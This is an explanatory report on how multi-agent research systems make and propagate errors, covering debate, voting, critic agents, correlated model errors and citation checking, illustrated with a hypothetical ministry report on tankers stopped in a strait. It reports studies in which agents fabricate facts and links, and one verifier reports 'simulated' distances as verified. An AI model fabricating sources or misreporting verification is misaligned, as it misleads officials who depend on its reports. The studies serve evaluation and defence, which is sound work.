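Agents rarely make errors when they summarize one page at a time. They make more when they combine pages, as AI-Q's search summaries and all the researcher agents do. Part of the difference in error rates may come from the models, since AI-Q gives its researcher a small one, and TrajectoryKit's single-page summaries contain far more errors than MS-Agent's. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that the strength of the model matters more than the agent's place in the chain, but they did not test this by swapping the models.

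In AI-Q, 70.8% of the researcher's sentences are faulty, compared with 30.9% of the orchestrator's, yet 84.7% of the errors in the final report began at the orchestrator. These figures are compatible because the researcher's rate covers everything it writes, whereas the 84.7% covers only errors that reached the reader. Hirsch and colleagues traced 200 of those errors to the orchestrator, 35 to the researcher and apparently one to the search summaries.

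Many of the researcher's faults never reach the report, because the orchestrator uses only part of the notes. Others stop counting as faults because the judge checks the final report against the full page, while the researcher sees only extracts. A sentence in the notes that goes beyond those extracts counts as a hallucination, but the same sentence can pass in the report if the rest of the page supports it.

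The tracing rule also shifts blame towards the end of the chain. Suppose the researcher invents a tanker's destination and attaches a link, and the orchestrator copies the destination but drops the link. The search starts with the orchestrator and stops at the missing citation, so the researcher's invention is not counted. If the orchestrator had kept the link, the search would have gone on to the researcher and found the invention. A perfect orchestrator would therefore not necessarily remove 84.7% of the errors.

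Citation recall is the percentage of sentences needing citations whose cited sources support them. AI-Q's recall was 58.7%, so the cited sources did not support about four in ten of those sentences, though many may still be true. Citation problems made up about 70% of the errors that began at AI-Q's orchestrator and 99% of those that began at MS-Agent's, partly because some of MS-Agent's citations pointed to internal notes. In TrajectoryKit, by contrast, 95% of the errors in the final report were hallucinations, often a precise statistic attached to a real source that did not contain it. TrajectoryKit was still competitive with MS-Agent on RACE, a general score for report quality, so a reader could not tell from that score alone that the two systems make different kinds of errors.

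Hirsch and colleagues then tried two repairs on AI-Q, separately, on 50 questions. One gave the orchestrator the original extracts from the pages the notes cited instead of the researchers' notes themselves, which were AI-Q's least reliable text. The other added a sentence telling the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. Citation precision in the table is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to.

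| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | RACE quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| New instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Both repairs require few resources, and neither lowered the quality score. Recall rose by about five points, but the standard errors of the recall figures are three to four points, so some or all of the gain could be due to chance. The original system alone scored 58.7% on the 20 questions and 64.5% on the 50.

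The new instruction also changed the mix of errors. Uncited output fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors, but all its citation errors together fell only from 70% to 60%. Some sentences that used to have no citation may now have one that supports only part of what they state. That could be worse for an official with little time, because a partial citation is harder to notice than a missing one.

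### When the whole run goes wrong

Testing sentences one at a time cannot detect that the agents answered the wrong question or stopped before they had finished. The standard catalogue of such failures is by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, which derives 14 kinds of failure from a close reading of 150 traces. Expert annotators applied the categories with high agreement (κ = 0.88), and the accompanying dataset has more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks. The 14 kinds fall into three groups:

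- **System design.** Agents ignore the task or their role, repeat steps, or do not recognise when to stop. A researcher asked for the tankers' destinations might return their tonnage.
- **Misalignment between agents.** Agents fail to ask for clarification, drift away from the task, or act against their own reasoning. A researcher might find two ships with the same name and pick one without asking which of them the coast guard stopped.
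- **Verification.** The run ends too early, nobody checks the result, or the check itself is wrong. A critic might approve "all seven were bound for our ports" after looking up two of the ships.

The categories of failure carry over to analytical reports, but their frequencies probably do not, because the traces are mainly of coding and mathematics with models that developers have since replaced. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline whose later stages settled on a confident probability without checking that the earlier stages had found substantial evidence, and classes this as a verification failure. In a report for the ministry, the same failure would appear as an unqualified "very likely" supported by almost no evidence.

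Such failures are also easy to overlook. According to *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, faulty runs often finish without an error message, and model judges given the same failed run may disagree about the cause. Even a correct label may not help much with the repair. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) labelled 44 failed runs "incorrect verification" and found five kinds of origin. In 16 runs an agent had invented something, in another 16 it had made a wrong decision, and the other 12 began with a corrupted hand-off, a misread observation or a defective brief. A better critic prompt might help with some of these, but a critic given the wrong question by the orchestrator will check the answer against that question.

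### From the first error to the visible one

Wang and colleagues studied where errors enter a long run and how far they travel, using 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems from two public collections. Most of the runs came from Who&When, in which agents answer questions that often require web research. A Claude model read the complete record of each run and marked the origin (the earliest error that led to the failure) and the symptom (the step at which the wrong output appeared as final or the run ended).

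In the Who&When runs, errors originated a median of 18% of the way through the run. Symptoms appeared a median of 5.5 steps later, or 67% of the run, and the longest delay was 126 steps. Of all 95 runs, 42% first went wrong through a bad decision made with adequate information, 26% through a fabricated fact or result, and 11% through a misread or dropped observation. In another ten runs, the manager agent passed on a garbled or substituted task, so the agents meant to answer the real question never received it.

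Fabrications surfaced after a median of 5 steps and misread observations after 8.5. Wang and colleagues explain that other agents usually accept and report an invented fact within a few turns, while a misread observation travels further before anyone sees the result. That is plausible, since a note that misreads a ship-tracking record still cites a real source and looks like any other note. But there were only ten misread observations, and going by the published percentages, about 23 of the 25 fabrications occurred in CaptainAgent. Errors of all kinds travel a median of 5 steps in that system, compared with 18 in Magentic-One, which has much longer runs. The fabrications may have surfaced quickly simply because CaptainAgent's runs are short.

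In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs, an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and continued anyway. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agents made a new plan that changed the next action but not the false belief behind it.

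These numbers suggest that more searching would not have prevented many of the failures, since the necessary information was already available. They do not show how often agents ignore contrary evidence in general, because the sample includes only failed runs. It excludes any run that succeeded because an agent noticed the evidence.

The labels also call for caution because a language model assigned them, and Wang and colleagues report no check of its agreement with human annotators. They do compare the origins it identified with the "decisive" mistakes that people had marked in 88 of the runs. The two matched in 40 runs, and the model placed the origin earlier in 37 and later in 11. An earlier origin makes sense because people tend to mark the step where an agent acts on a false assumption rather than the step where the assumption entered the plan. The comparison lends some support to the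 figures on position, but none to the distinction between a fabrication and a misreading, which Wang and colleagues call the hardest part of the labelling.

A text search, which does not depend on the labels, showed that the model provider's content filter had stopped the orchestrator in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in the full collection. In 25 of those 26 runs, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Reports on wars and weapons could plausibly trigger such filters more often than ordinary questions do, so a system that drafts them should stop with a visible error when a model call fails.

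### The Predictive Defense trial

Few of these studies involve anything like an intelligence report. One exception is a small trial that Dimyanoglu (2026) describes in *Can AI Do Intelligence Analysis?*, a post of 3 June on the Predictive Defense blog. The trial was a weekend project, an attempt to build a team of analysts from AI agents in six roles. An interviewer asked the customer what decision the report was for, a planner chose the sources, and a collector retrieved the material. A coordinator then selected the analytical techniques, a layer of analyst agents applied them, and a reporter wrote the result with the main judgment first.

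The design included sensible precautions. The planner worked from a database of trusted sources, and the system passed each source's trust score into the analysis along with its information. The collector did not receive the question, so that it could not search for evidence favouring one answer. It had to copy passages word for word and flag anything from the open web as unverified. The analysts generated scenarios, tried to refute them and examined their assumptions, and they could request more material if they found a gap.

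Dimyanoglu nevertheless concluded that the pipeline did not work. One person's weekend project is weak evidence about such systems in general, but this one's design has an instructive gap. The precautions on sources control what the collector brings in, but not what an analyst agent adds from its training. If the collector found no figures on who else uses the strait, an analyst agent could supply an outdated share of traffic. The trust scores would not help, because the figure would not have come from a scored source.

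In AI-Q, about 30% of the errors traced to the orchestrator were statements that its inputs did not support. In one case, Hirsch and colleagues found that the cited page discussed some of the points the orchestrator had added, even though they were absent from its inputs. They suspect that these points came from the model's prior knowledge. Such statements are hard to catch because a reviewer who opens the link may find that part of the sentence is right.

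## Whether critic agents, debate and voting catch errors

Many multi-agent systems try to catch errors before a report goes out by having agents check one another's work, usually through a critic agent, a debate or a vote.

A critic returns a list of faults in the analyst's draft, such as the missing figures on who else uses the strait. The analyst then changes the judgment or asks for the figures, and the critic reads the new version. The exchange ends when the critic raises no more objections or the system reaches its limit on rounds.

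In a debate, several agents answer the same question separately. One may conclude that the stops are customs enforcement, while two others conclude that they are pressure on the importing country. Each agent then reads the others' answers and reasons, and keeps or changes its own answer. The system takes the majority answer when all the agents agree or after a fixed number of rounds.

In voting, the system asks the same question several times, using one model or several with no discussion between them, and takes the most common answer. This works only if matching answers can be counted. Short answers such as "customs enforcement" can be counted this way, but five drafts of a report will all differ, so the system has to vote on individual claims and judgments before writing the text.

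### What extra voters are worth

Suppose three agents are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right whenever all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

If the three agents always err together, the majority is right only 80% of the time, so the ministry gains no accuracy by paying for the second and third agents. If they behave like a single agent on half the questions and independently on the rest, the majority is right 84.8% of the time.

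Claims of very high reliability tend to assume that agents make errors independently. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), who work for a company that sells agents, calculate that five voters that are each wrong 5% of the time would together be wrong only 0.11% of the time. They justify the assumption on the grounds that each run uses a different random seed and temperature setting. These differences change how a model picks its words but not what it learned in training. If all five voters gave the same wrong answer to just one question in a hundred, their joint error rate would be at least 1%, about nine times the calculated figure.

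In tests, language models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a second collection, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from faulty answer keys, because good models will agree on the right answer and be marked wrong together. Still, a ministry that upgrades all its agents can expect fewer errors but not necessarily more varied ones.

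A recent test on Colombian law is closer to the ministry's question about the legal basis for the stops. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of the questions the vote was wrong even though at least one model had the right answer. The comparison somewhat favours the best model, since it can be identified only after the answers have been marked.

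Forecasts show the same pattern. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. If n forecasters make errors of equal size with an average correlation r, averaging their forecasts is worth as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

independent ones. For three models with r = 0.77, that is about 1.2. The study cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, which would make three people worth 1.9 to 2.5. The contrast is probably overstated, because the human range comes from earlier research, and a surprising outcome makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction however different they are.

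### Debate compared with voting

Debate usually beats a single answer, but it also uses much more computation, so it is fairer to compare it with a vote. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared the two using five agents on seven sets of questions. With the small model Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1%, the best form of debate 73.8% and a vote 76.9%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. The vote also used less computation than debate because it needed only the agents' first answers.

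Choi and colleagues also offer an explanation. In their model, an agent's belief works like a tally. Suppose an agent starts with three points for the correct explanation, customs enforcement, and two for pressure, so its belief in the correct one is 0.6. It reads five other answers, each with a 60% chance of being correct, and adds a point for each. On average it adds three points to the correct side and two to the other, and its belief is still 0.6. In a particular debate, four correct answers would raise the belief to 0.7 and two would lower it to 0.5, but these movements cancel out:

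E(pₜ | round t − 1) = pₜ₋₁

Here pₜ is the agent's belief in the correct answer after round t. The result holds if the other agents are, on average, as likely to be right as the agent itself, and if agents count answers without weighing the reasons for them. Debate can therefore help only if something in it pushes agents towards the correct answer. To test this, Choi and colleagues froze each agent's answer as soon as it was correct. After five rounds, the score on formal logic rose from 50% to 68%. A working system can't do this because it has no answer key, but a source document that contains the answer could have a similar effect.

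*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) is the largest of these comparisons and uses 23 small open-weight models. It compares a three-round debate among three agents with a vote over nine separate answers, so that both methods generate nine answers.

| Task | One answer | Debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic questions | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
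| Common-sense questions | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| Biographies (correct share of checkable claims) | 54.6% | 55.6% | 64.6% |

In the first three rows, only the gap on common-sense questions is larger than chance would explain. The debate used 3.4 times as many tokens because the agents reread one another's text in every round. Writing biographies is the task closest to report writing, but the 64.6% comes from pooling the claims of nine biographies and is not the score of any single biography a reader could use.

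Nearly all the benefit of debate came from the first exchange. In ten teams of mixed models, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the agents read one another's answers once, then stayed about level through the fifth round. In long debates, the transcripts outgrew some models' context windows, and the agents returned empty answers, which were scored as wrong. In one comparison, debate trailed voting by 1.8 points before this fault was fixed and by 0.1 afterward. A ministry's system could fail in the same way without anyone noticing, so it should reject empty answers instead of counting them.

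Results with other models and tasks are more mixed. *MADIAVE* (2025) used GPT-4o to infer product attributes that a listing does not state. Debate scored 87.9% and voting 86.7% with ten model calls each, compared with 85.7% for a single answer, although the calls in a debate are longer. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) tested open-weight models under the same limit on computation and also found debate slightly ahead on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out. Overall, debate and voting are about equally accurate, and voting takes less computation.

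A single agent with the same budget is also hard to beat. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave one agent as many reasoning tokens as a team and found that it matched or outperformed the team on questions that require combining several facts. They argue that a message between agents cannot contain more information about the evidence than the evidence itself, so an agent that can read everything loses nothing by working alone. They expect teams to catch up when a single agent makes poor use of a long context. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) mentions one comparison of discussion and voting in which the ranking reversed when each agent had its own context, as most research agents do.

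Nearly all these tasks have short answers that a program can mark. An exception is the test of debate on news summaries by Choi and colleagues, where the scores hardly changed between rounds. But those scores measure how many words a summary shares with a reference text, so they are a poor measure of whether the summary is true.

### How a wrong view wins a debate

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, October 2026) classifies the failures in 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended in a wrong answer. Teams of three to seven agents, using open-weight models, debated questions on finance, medicine, ethics, coding and other subjects. The paper groups the failures into reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery from errors, coordination, and the use of tools and evidence. A debate could have several failures. The most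 common specific ones were keeping a wrong framing after a correction, in 62% of the debates, and agreeing too early, in 60%.

In the strait case, such a failure might begin with two of three agents taking "seven out of seven" as proof of a campaign against the importing country. The third answers that nobody can tell without the traffic figures, but changes its answer in the second round after reading the other two agents' confident ones. When the figures arrive in the third round, the agents are already discussing how long the campaign will last, and they treat the figures as a detail.

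That example follows the order seen in the data. Individual mistakes in reasoning were most common in the first round, errors of all kinds peaked in the second, and later rounds consisted increasingly of failed repairs. After agreeing too early, agents were 2.8 times as likely to ignore a tool's result, and 1.6 times as likely to ignore a correction, as agents at the same stage of debates without early agreement. These are associations, so hard questions may partly explain both the early agreement and what followed it.

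The majority's initial answer usually became the final answer, whether it was right or wrong. Based on the published percentages, debates that began with a wrong majority ended with the right answer about a third of the time, while those that began with a right majority failed to end with the right answer about 9% of the time. When only a minority began with the right answer, that answer prevailed in about 41% of debates with three agents but only 12% of those with seven. Right minorities lost most often on ethical questions, where there is little to look up. There is probably also little to look up when judging a government's intentions.

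The agents' stated confidence rose by 5.5 points during debates that ended with the correct answer and by 10.5 points during debates that ended with a wrong one, where it finished at 89 out of 100. A system that ends the debate when its agents are confident would therefore accept many wrong answers.

To see which failures matter, Pitre and colleagues also examined 500 debates that ended with the correct answer. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both the failed and the successful debates, but early agreement appeared in 71% of the failed debates and 20% of the successful ones. Some of that gap may come from the labelling, because a language model labelled the two groups under different instructions, and those for failed debates assumed that something had gone wrong.

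### Early signs of failure

Debates in which the agents agreed in the first round reached the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 46% for longer debates. Much of the difference arises because agents agree sooner on easy questions, but the ministry can still use first-round disagreement to identify questions that a person should review.

Pitre and colleagues also trained a program to predict three failures one round before they began. It uses how the agents' answers are divided, how often those answers change and how confident the agents claim to be, but not the content of their arguments.

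| Failure | Share detected before it began | Share of warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing too early | 69% | 60% |
| Not resolving a disagreement | 70% | 52% |
| Not recovering after an agent gave no answer | 74% | 88% |

The results are useful, though well short of the "very high recall" that the paper's introduction claims. As an alternative, simple rules give mixed results. A warning whenever the agents disagree would precede 97% of the cases of early agreement, but only 45% of the warnings would be right, barely more than the 44% of test debates that had that failure. A warning whenever an agent gives no answer works much better, detecting 92% of the failures to recover, with 74% of its warnings right. Nobody has yet shown with these debates that acting on a warning improves the final answer.

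### What a critic's approval is worth

A system that revises a draft until the critic accepts it could be making the draft truer or only more acceptable to that critic. None of these experiments followed drafts through such a loop and checked them against the facts, but a simple calculation shows what the answer depends on. Let t be the share of drafted claims that are true, a the chance that the critic accepts a true claim, and b the chance that it accepts a false one. If each revision is a fresh attempt, the share of accepted claims that are true is

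t a / (t a + (1 − t) b)

With t = 0.8, a = 0.9 and b = 0.4, 90% of accepted claims are true, so the critic halves the error rate. If the critic misses the same errors as the writer and accepts false claims as readily as true ones (b = 0.9), the share stays at 80%. The formula does not depend on the number of rounds, so a claim that passes on the sixth attempt is no more likely to be true than one that passes on the first.

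In practice, the analyst revises in response to the critic's objections, which can make the report more or less accurate. If the critic asks who else uses the strait and the analyst gets the traffic figures, the next draft is more likely to be true. But the analyst could instead change "is singling out our cargoes" to the more careful-sounding "appears to be paying particular attention to our cargoes", and the critic may accept it although the evidence is the same. If such changes raised b from 0.4 to 0.8, the share of true claims would fall from 90% to 82%.

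The best available evidence on shared errors comes from a study by Kim, Garg and colleagues, which used one model's answers to mark another's. Each marking model overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It also underrated more accurate models, because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong. A weak critic could therefore lead a strong writer to remove a true claim. The marking models had no sources to consult, so a critic that can open the documents might do considerably better.

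The ministry can guard against cosmetic revision by requiring the system to record what new evidence resolved each objection. If only the wording changed, the objection should stay open.

### Sources, a different model and recorded dissent

Giving agents access to sources has the strongest support. Pitre and colleagues tested debating agents on two sets of questions that require combining several facts, and found that retrieval reduced the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven did not significantly reduce failures, nor did adding a supervisor or explicit roles. The debating agents had the evidence rather than a separate critic, so the result only indirectly supports giving a critic sources. Another reason to do so is that if the researcher hands over only its notes, the critic cannot detect anything invented in them. The critic needs the original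 passages and should be able to search for whatever the notes omit.

A critic also needs criteria to check against. In *VeriLA*, Sung, Kim and Zhang (2025) trained a separate checker for agents' steps on human labels and on criteria that people had written for each type of agent. Its average accuracy in judging whether a step had failed was 88%. The steps came from arithmetic and other short reasoning problems solved by GPT-4o. For the largest set, the researchers kept only the steps on which all three annotators agreed, which removed many of the difficult cases.

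Using a different model for the critic probably helps, but less than its name or maker might suggest. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to tell which models fail differently. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed pairs of answers, separately and together. Two texts built in similar ways take up less space together:

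distance = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

C is the compressed length, and xy is the two texts joined. The researchers removed the part of this distance explained by the mix of characters alone, then compared the rest with the models' shared wrong answers on ten other tests. On a scale where 0 is chance, agreement on wrong answers was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different. When pairs were compared by the meaning of their answers instead, the figures were almost the same (0.141 and 0.139). Even the most different pairs shared more errors than expected by chance, so a critic chosen for its difference from the writer will still miss some of the writer's mistakes.

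In the study by Ferreira and colleagues, debate teams that combined different models overturned 64% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 43% for teams that used only one model. However, a vote among the same mixed models was about one point more accurate than their debate, and a team's accuracy depended mainly on how capable its models were. The ministry should therefore look for a critic from another developer that is about as capable as the writer, and test it on errors the writer has made.

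Assigning different personalities to copies of one model is a poor substitute. In the same study, three nearly identical personas reduced accuracy by 4 to 7 points on school mathematics, academic and common-sense questions, and more varied personas recovered only part of that loss. The personas were deliberately odd (one was a Zen master who speaks in riddles), so a plain instruction to look for faults may do less harm.

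The case for recording dissent is that systems so often discard right answers, as the Colombian vote and the seven-agent debates did. No experiment here measured whether readers decide better when they see the dissent, but keeping it costs little. The agents should write down their first answers before they read anyone else's, and the system should save these unchanged. If a minority answer would alter a key judgment, it should go into the report with its evidence and whatever would settle the matter:

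> Two of the three analyses concluded that the coast guard is singling out our cargoes. The third found no basis for this, because the share of traffic bound for our ports is unknown. Port records for the past month would settle the question.

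## Checking that sources exist, support the claims and can be trusted

A critic with access to the sources still has to know what to check, because a citation can fail in four ways. The source may not exist. It may exist but not support the claim. It may support the claim but come from someone who was in no position to know. Several sources may also support the claim only because they all copied it from the same place.

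### One claim and two news stories

Suppose the strait report states that all seven tankers were bound for the ministry's ports, and cites a national newspaper and a shipping website. Both links open, and both stories give the number of tankers and their destination. The sources exist and support the whole claim, so most automatic citation tests would check nothing further.

The third check is how the reporters got their information. Neither was near the strait. Both stories credit a news agency's dispatch, which quotes the coast guard's spokesman. The coast guard has seen the ships' papers, so it is in a position to know where they were heading. It may also have a motive to mislead, since a government that wants to pressure the ministry gains if the ministry believes itself to be the target.

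The fourth check is whether the sources are independent. Two stories that rely on one dispatch, which relies on one spokesman, count as one source. The port authority's list of expected arrivals would be a second source, because shipping agents fill it in without consulting the coast guard. If only four of the seven tankers are on that list, the spokesman is still the ministry's only source for the other three.

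Circular reporting occurs when one source's claim is repeated in a way that looks like confirmation by several sources. Suppose the ministry initially gives the claim a 50% chance of being true, and a dispatch like this one is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. One dispatch raises the probability to 75%. A second, independent dispatch would raise it to 90%, because the odds would be 3 × 3 = 9 to 1. Copies of the first dispatch would leave it at 75%, however many there were. An agent that counted five copies as five independent sources would put the odds at 3⁵ = 243 to 1 and treat the claim as practically certain.

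A multi-agent system can make it harder to notice when several sources repeat the same report. Suppose a newspaper and a website both repeat a ministry's report. If one researcher finds the newspaper and another finds the website, the analyst sees two notes with different links. If the ministry also publishes a summary of its report, a searcher may return it the following week as a third source.

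### Links to pages that never existed

Existence is the easiest thing to check, because a program can request the page. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch did this for two collections of answers in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (April 2026). The first collection contains ten commercial systems' 2025 answers to the 100 tasks of DeepResearch Bench. When a request failed, the program looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. Rao and colleagues classed a dead link with a saved copy as stale and one without a copy as invented. The table shows six of the ten systems.

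| System | Links | Dead | Apparently invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |

Both percentages are shares of all the system's links. The counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269 links. The abstract gives 53,090, which probably covers all 23 systems in the collection.

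Rao and colleagues conclude that research agents invent links more often than models with a search tool (10.7% compared with 4.8%). But this finding mostly reflects Gemini's agent, which supplied almost three quarters of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent invented links less often than the average for models with search.

Distinguishing stale links from invented ones is more useful because it indicates what went wrong. None of the dead links from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had a saved copy, which suggests that these models wrote addresses from memory instead of copying them from search results. Most of the dead links from OpenAI's research agent were stale, as expected if it had searched a slightly outdated index.

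However, the method can count a real link as invented if the page has gone offline and the archive never saved it. This error raises the rates, although Rao and colleagues call them lower bounds. It could matter more for the strait than for their questions, because a news story from this morning may move or disappear before the archive saves it.

The second collection contains 168,021 links from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 across 32 fields. Of these links, 8.2% were dead, ranging from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. The rate varied more between fields for individual models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare and medicine. The links come from the search records that each service returns with its answer, so some may lead to pages that the model found but did not cite. The ministry should measure dead links on its own subjects,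 since an average over other fields may be far off.

Rao and colleagues then gave the three models a checking tool, urlhealth, for 435 of the questions. The tool classifies a link as live, dead, probably invented or unknown, and the model can replace or drop bad links. The share of failed links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 0.6% figure may be somewhat too low, because a separate breakdown of every link the models proposed classifies 2.4% of the links from GPT-5.1 as dead or probably invented.

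The status of between 10% and 20% of the links remained unknown, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated access. When the researchers opened 600 of these links in a real browser, 89% led to working sites. A system that deletes every link it cannot open would lose many good sources.

A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, had the same tool, but 7.5% of its links were still dead because it kept proposing links the tool had already rejected. Letting a program remove failed links is safer than relying on a model to act on a warning. Rao and colleagues also suggest allowing links only to pages the agent has visited. A program can enforce this by comparing the report's links with the log of the run.

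AI-Q already keeps a numbered list of the addresses its agents have verified. But the annotation guidelines that Hirsch and colleagues used warn that the writer may take information from the titles on that list, and a headline such as "Coast guard targets our tankers" can claim more than its article does.

### Citation recall and precision

Once the dead links are gone, the two measures that Hirsch and colleagues applied to AI-Q summarise how well the remaining citations support the report:

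citation recall = claims that their cited sources support / claims that need a citation

citation precision = citations that support their claim / all citations

Suppose the strait report has 40 claims that need a citation, and 50 citations. The cited sources support 28 of the claims, so recall is 28/40 = 70%. Of the citations, 45 support the claim they are attached to, so precision is 45/50 = 90%. Of the 12 unsupported claims, nine might have no citation and three might have one bad citation each. The other two bad citations would then be attached to claims that another source supports.

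Precision alone would not reflect the nine claims without a citation. AI-Q also has precision well above recall. Either measure can also rise without the report improving. Deleting doubtful citations raises precision, and deleting uncited claims raises recall, even if the ministry needed one of those claims.

An evaluator also has to decide how to treat citations that support only part of a sentence. If one story gives the number of tankers and another gives their destinations, the two together support a sentence that states both, so it counts as supported when recall is measured. A strict precision rule, which requires each citation to support the whole sentence, would fail both citations. Scores from tests with different rules are therefore hard to compare.

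Neither measure shows whether the source is right. If the spokesman lied about the destinations, the two news stories still count as two good citations. Both measures also give the tankers' tonnage the same weight as their destination, and neither accounts for evidence that the writer left out.

A good score also does not prove that the writer used the cited source. Rao and colleagues mention a 2024 study in which the model wrote up to 57% of its cited statements from memory and then attached a page that happened to match.

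### Scores from published tests

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, June 2025) presents a test of citation precision. A model judge extracts each statement with its link, removes duplicates and checks whether the linked page supports the statement. The test excludes sentences without citations, so its score doesn't measure recall.

*DRACO*, a benchmark that Perplexity published in February 2026, scores reports against criteria that experts wrote for each of 100 tasks. About five criteria per task concern citations of primary documents. The citation score is the share of those criteria that the report meets, weighted by importance.

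| System | Precision, DeepResearch Bench, June 2025 | Citation quality, DRACO, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 64.6% (with Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Gemini Deep Research | 81.4% (2.5 Pro) | 51.5% (December 2025 version) |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0% | 45.8% (o3) |
| Grok Deeper Search | 83.6% | not tested |
| Claude with search | 93.7% (3.7 Sonnet) | 56.2% (Opus 4.6) |

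A news story can support a sentence without being the primary document that an expert expected, so the lower numbers in the second column do not mean that citations got worse. Perplexity, which came first, took the tasks from its own users' requests. The scores also depend on the judge. Perplexity's best system scored 70.5% overall with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, 50.4% with GPT-5.2 and 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the top four systems kept their order.

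Du and colleagues also count supported citations per report. Gemini had the most, with 111, compared with 31 for Perplexity. But such counts depend on the length of the report, as the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) points out.

Gemini's precision may also be overstated. Rao and colleagues note that the benchmark assumes every cited page can be retrieved, but 18.5% of Gemini's links on these tasks were dead when they tried them. If the 81.4% covers only pages that opened, about 66% of Gemini's citations both opened and supported the claim (0.815 × 0.814 ≈ 0.66). The figure may have been higher in June 2025, since some links probably stopped working between the two tests.

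*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, May 2026), a study from the consultancy PwC, tested 14 models on 130 questions. For each cited sentence, a program fetched the page, and a model judged whether the page was on the same topic and whether it supported the facts. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 99% working links, 96% relevant pages and 77% support. The figures were 100%, 94% and 48% for GPT-5.4, and 94%, 81% and 49% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An official who opens a link and finds a page on the right topic has therefore learned very little about whether the sentence is right.

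The rates of support are well below the research agents' precision in the June 2025 test, and the method probably explains part of the gap. Onweller's program applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. If the model meant to cite only the last sentence, the others may fail the check. The judge also counted uncertain cases as failures. The researchers calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts but report no rate of agreement.

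Onweller and colleagues then varied the number of tool calls an agent could make. Citation support for GPT-5.4 fell from 79% with two calls to 46% with ten and 17% with 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% with two calls to 58% with 150. The drop of about 42% reported in the abstract is an average in percentage points. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts when they combine many pages. It is also possible that an agent with two calls makes only a few simple claims, which are easy to support. In either case, each claim still needs to be checked against the page it cites, however much the agent searches.

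Two open-source research systems scored close to zero on citations in *DREAM*, a test from February 2026, because they rarely tied a claim to a source. One of them used Claude Opus 4.6, so a strong model does not help much if the system around it doesn't make it cite sources.

A system can also cite sources well and still make false statements. *DeepResearchEval* (January 2026) reports the share of each system's statements that are factual, which ranged across seven systems from 59% for Perplexity to 76% for DeepSeek. Perplexity came last even though it led the research agents in both citation tests. The tests used different versions and questions, so the contrast is only suggestive, but the ministry should not infer one score from the other.

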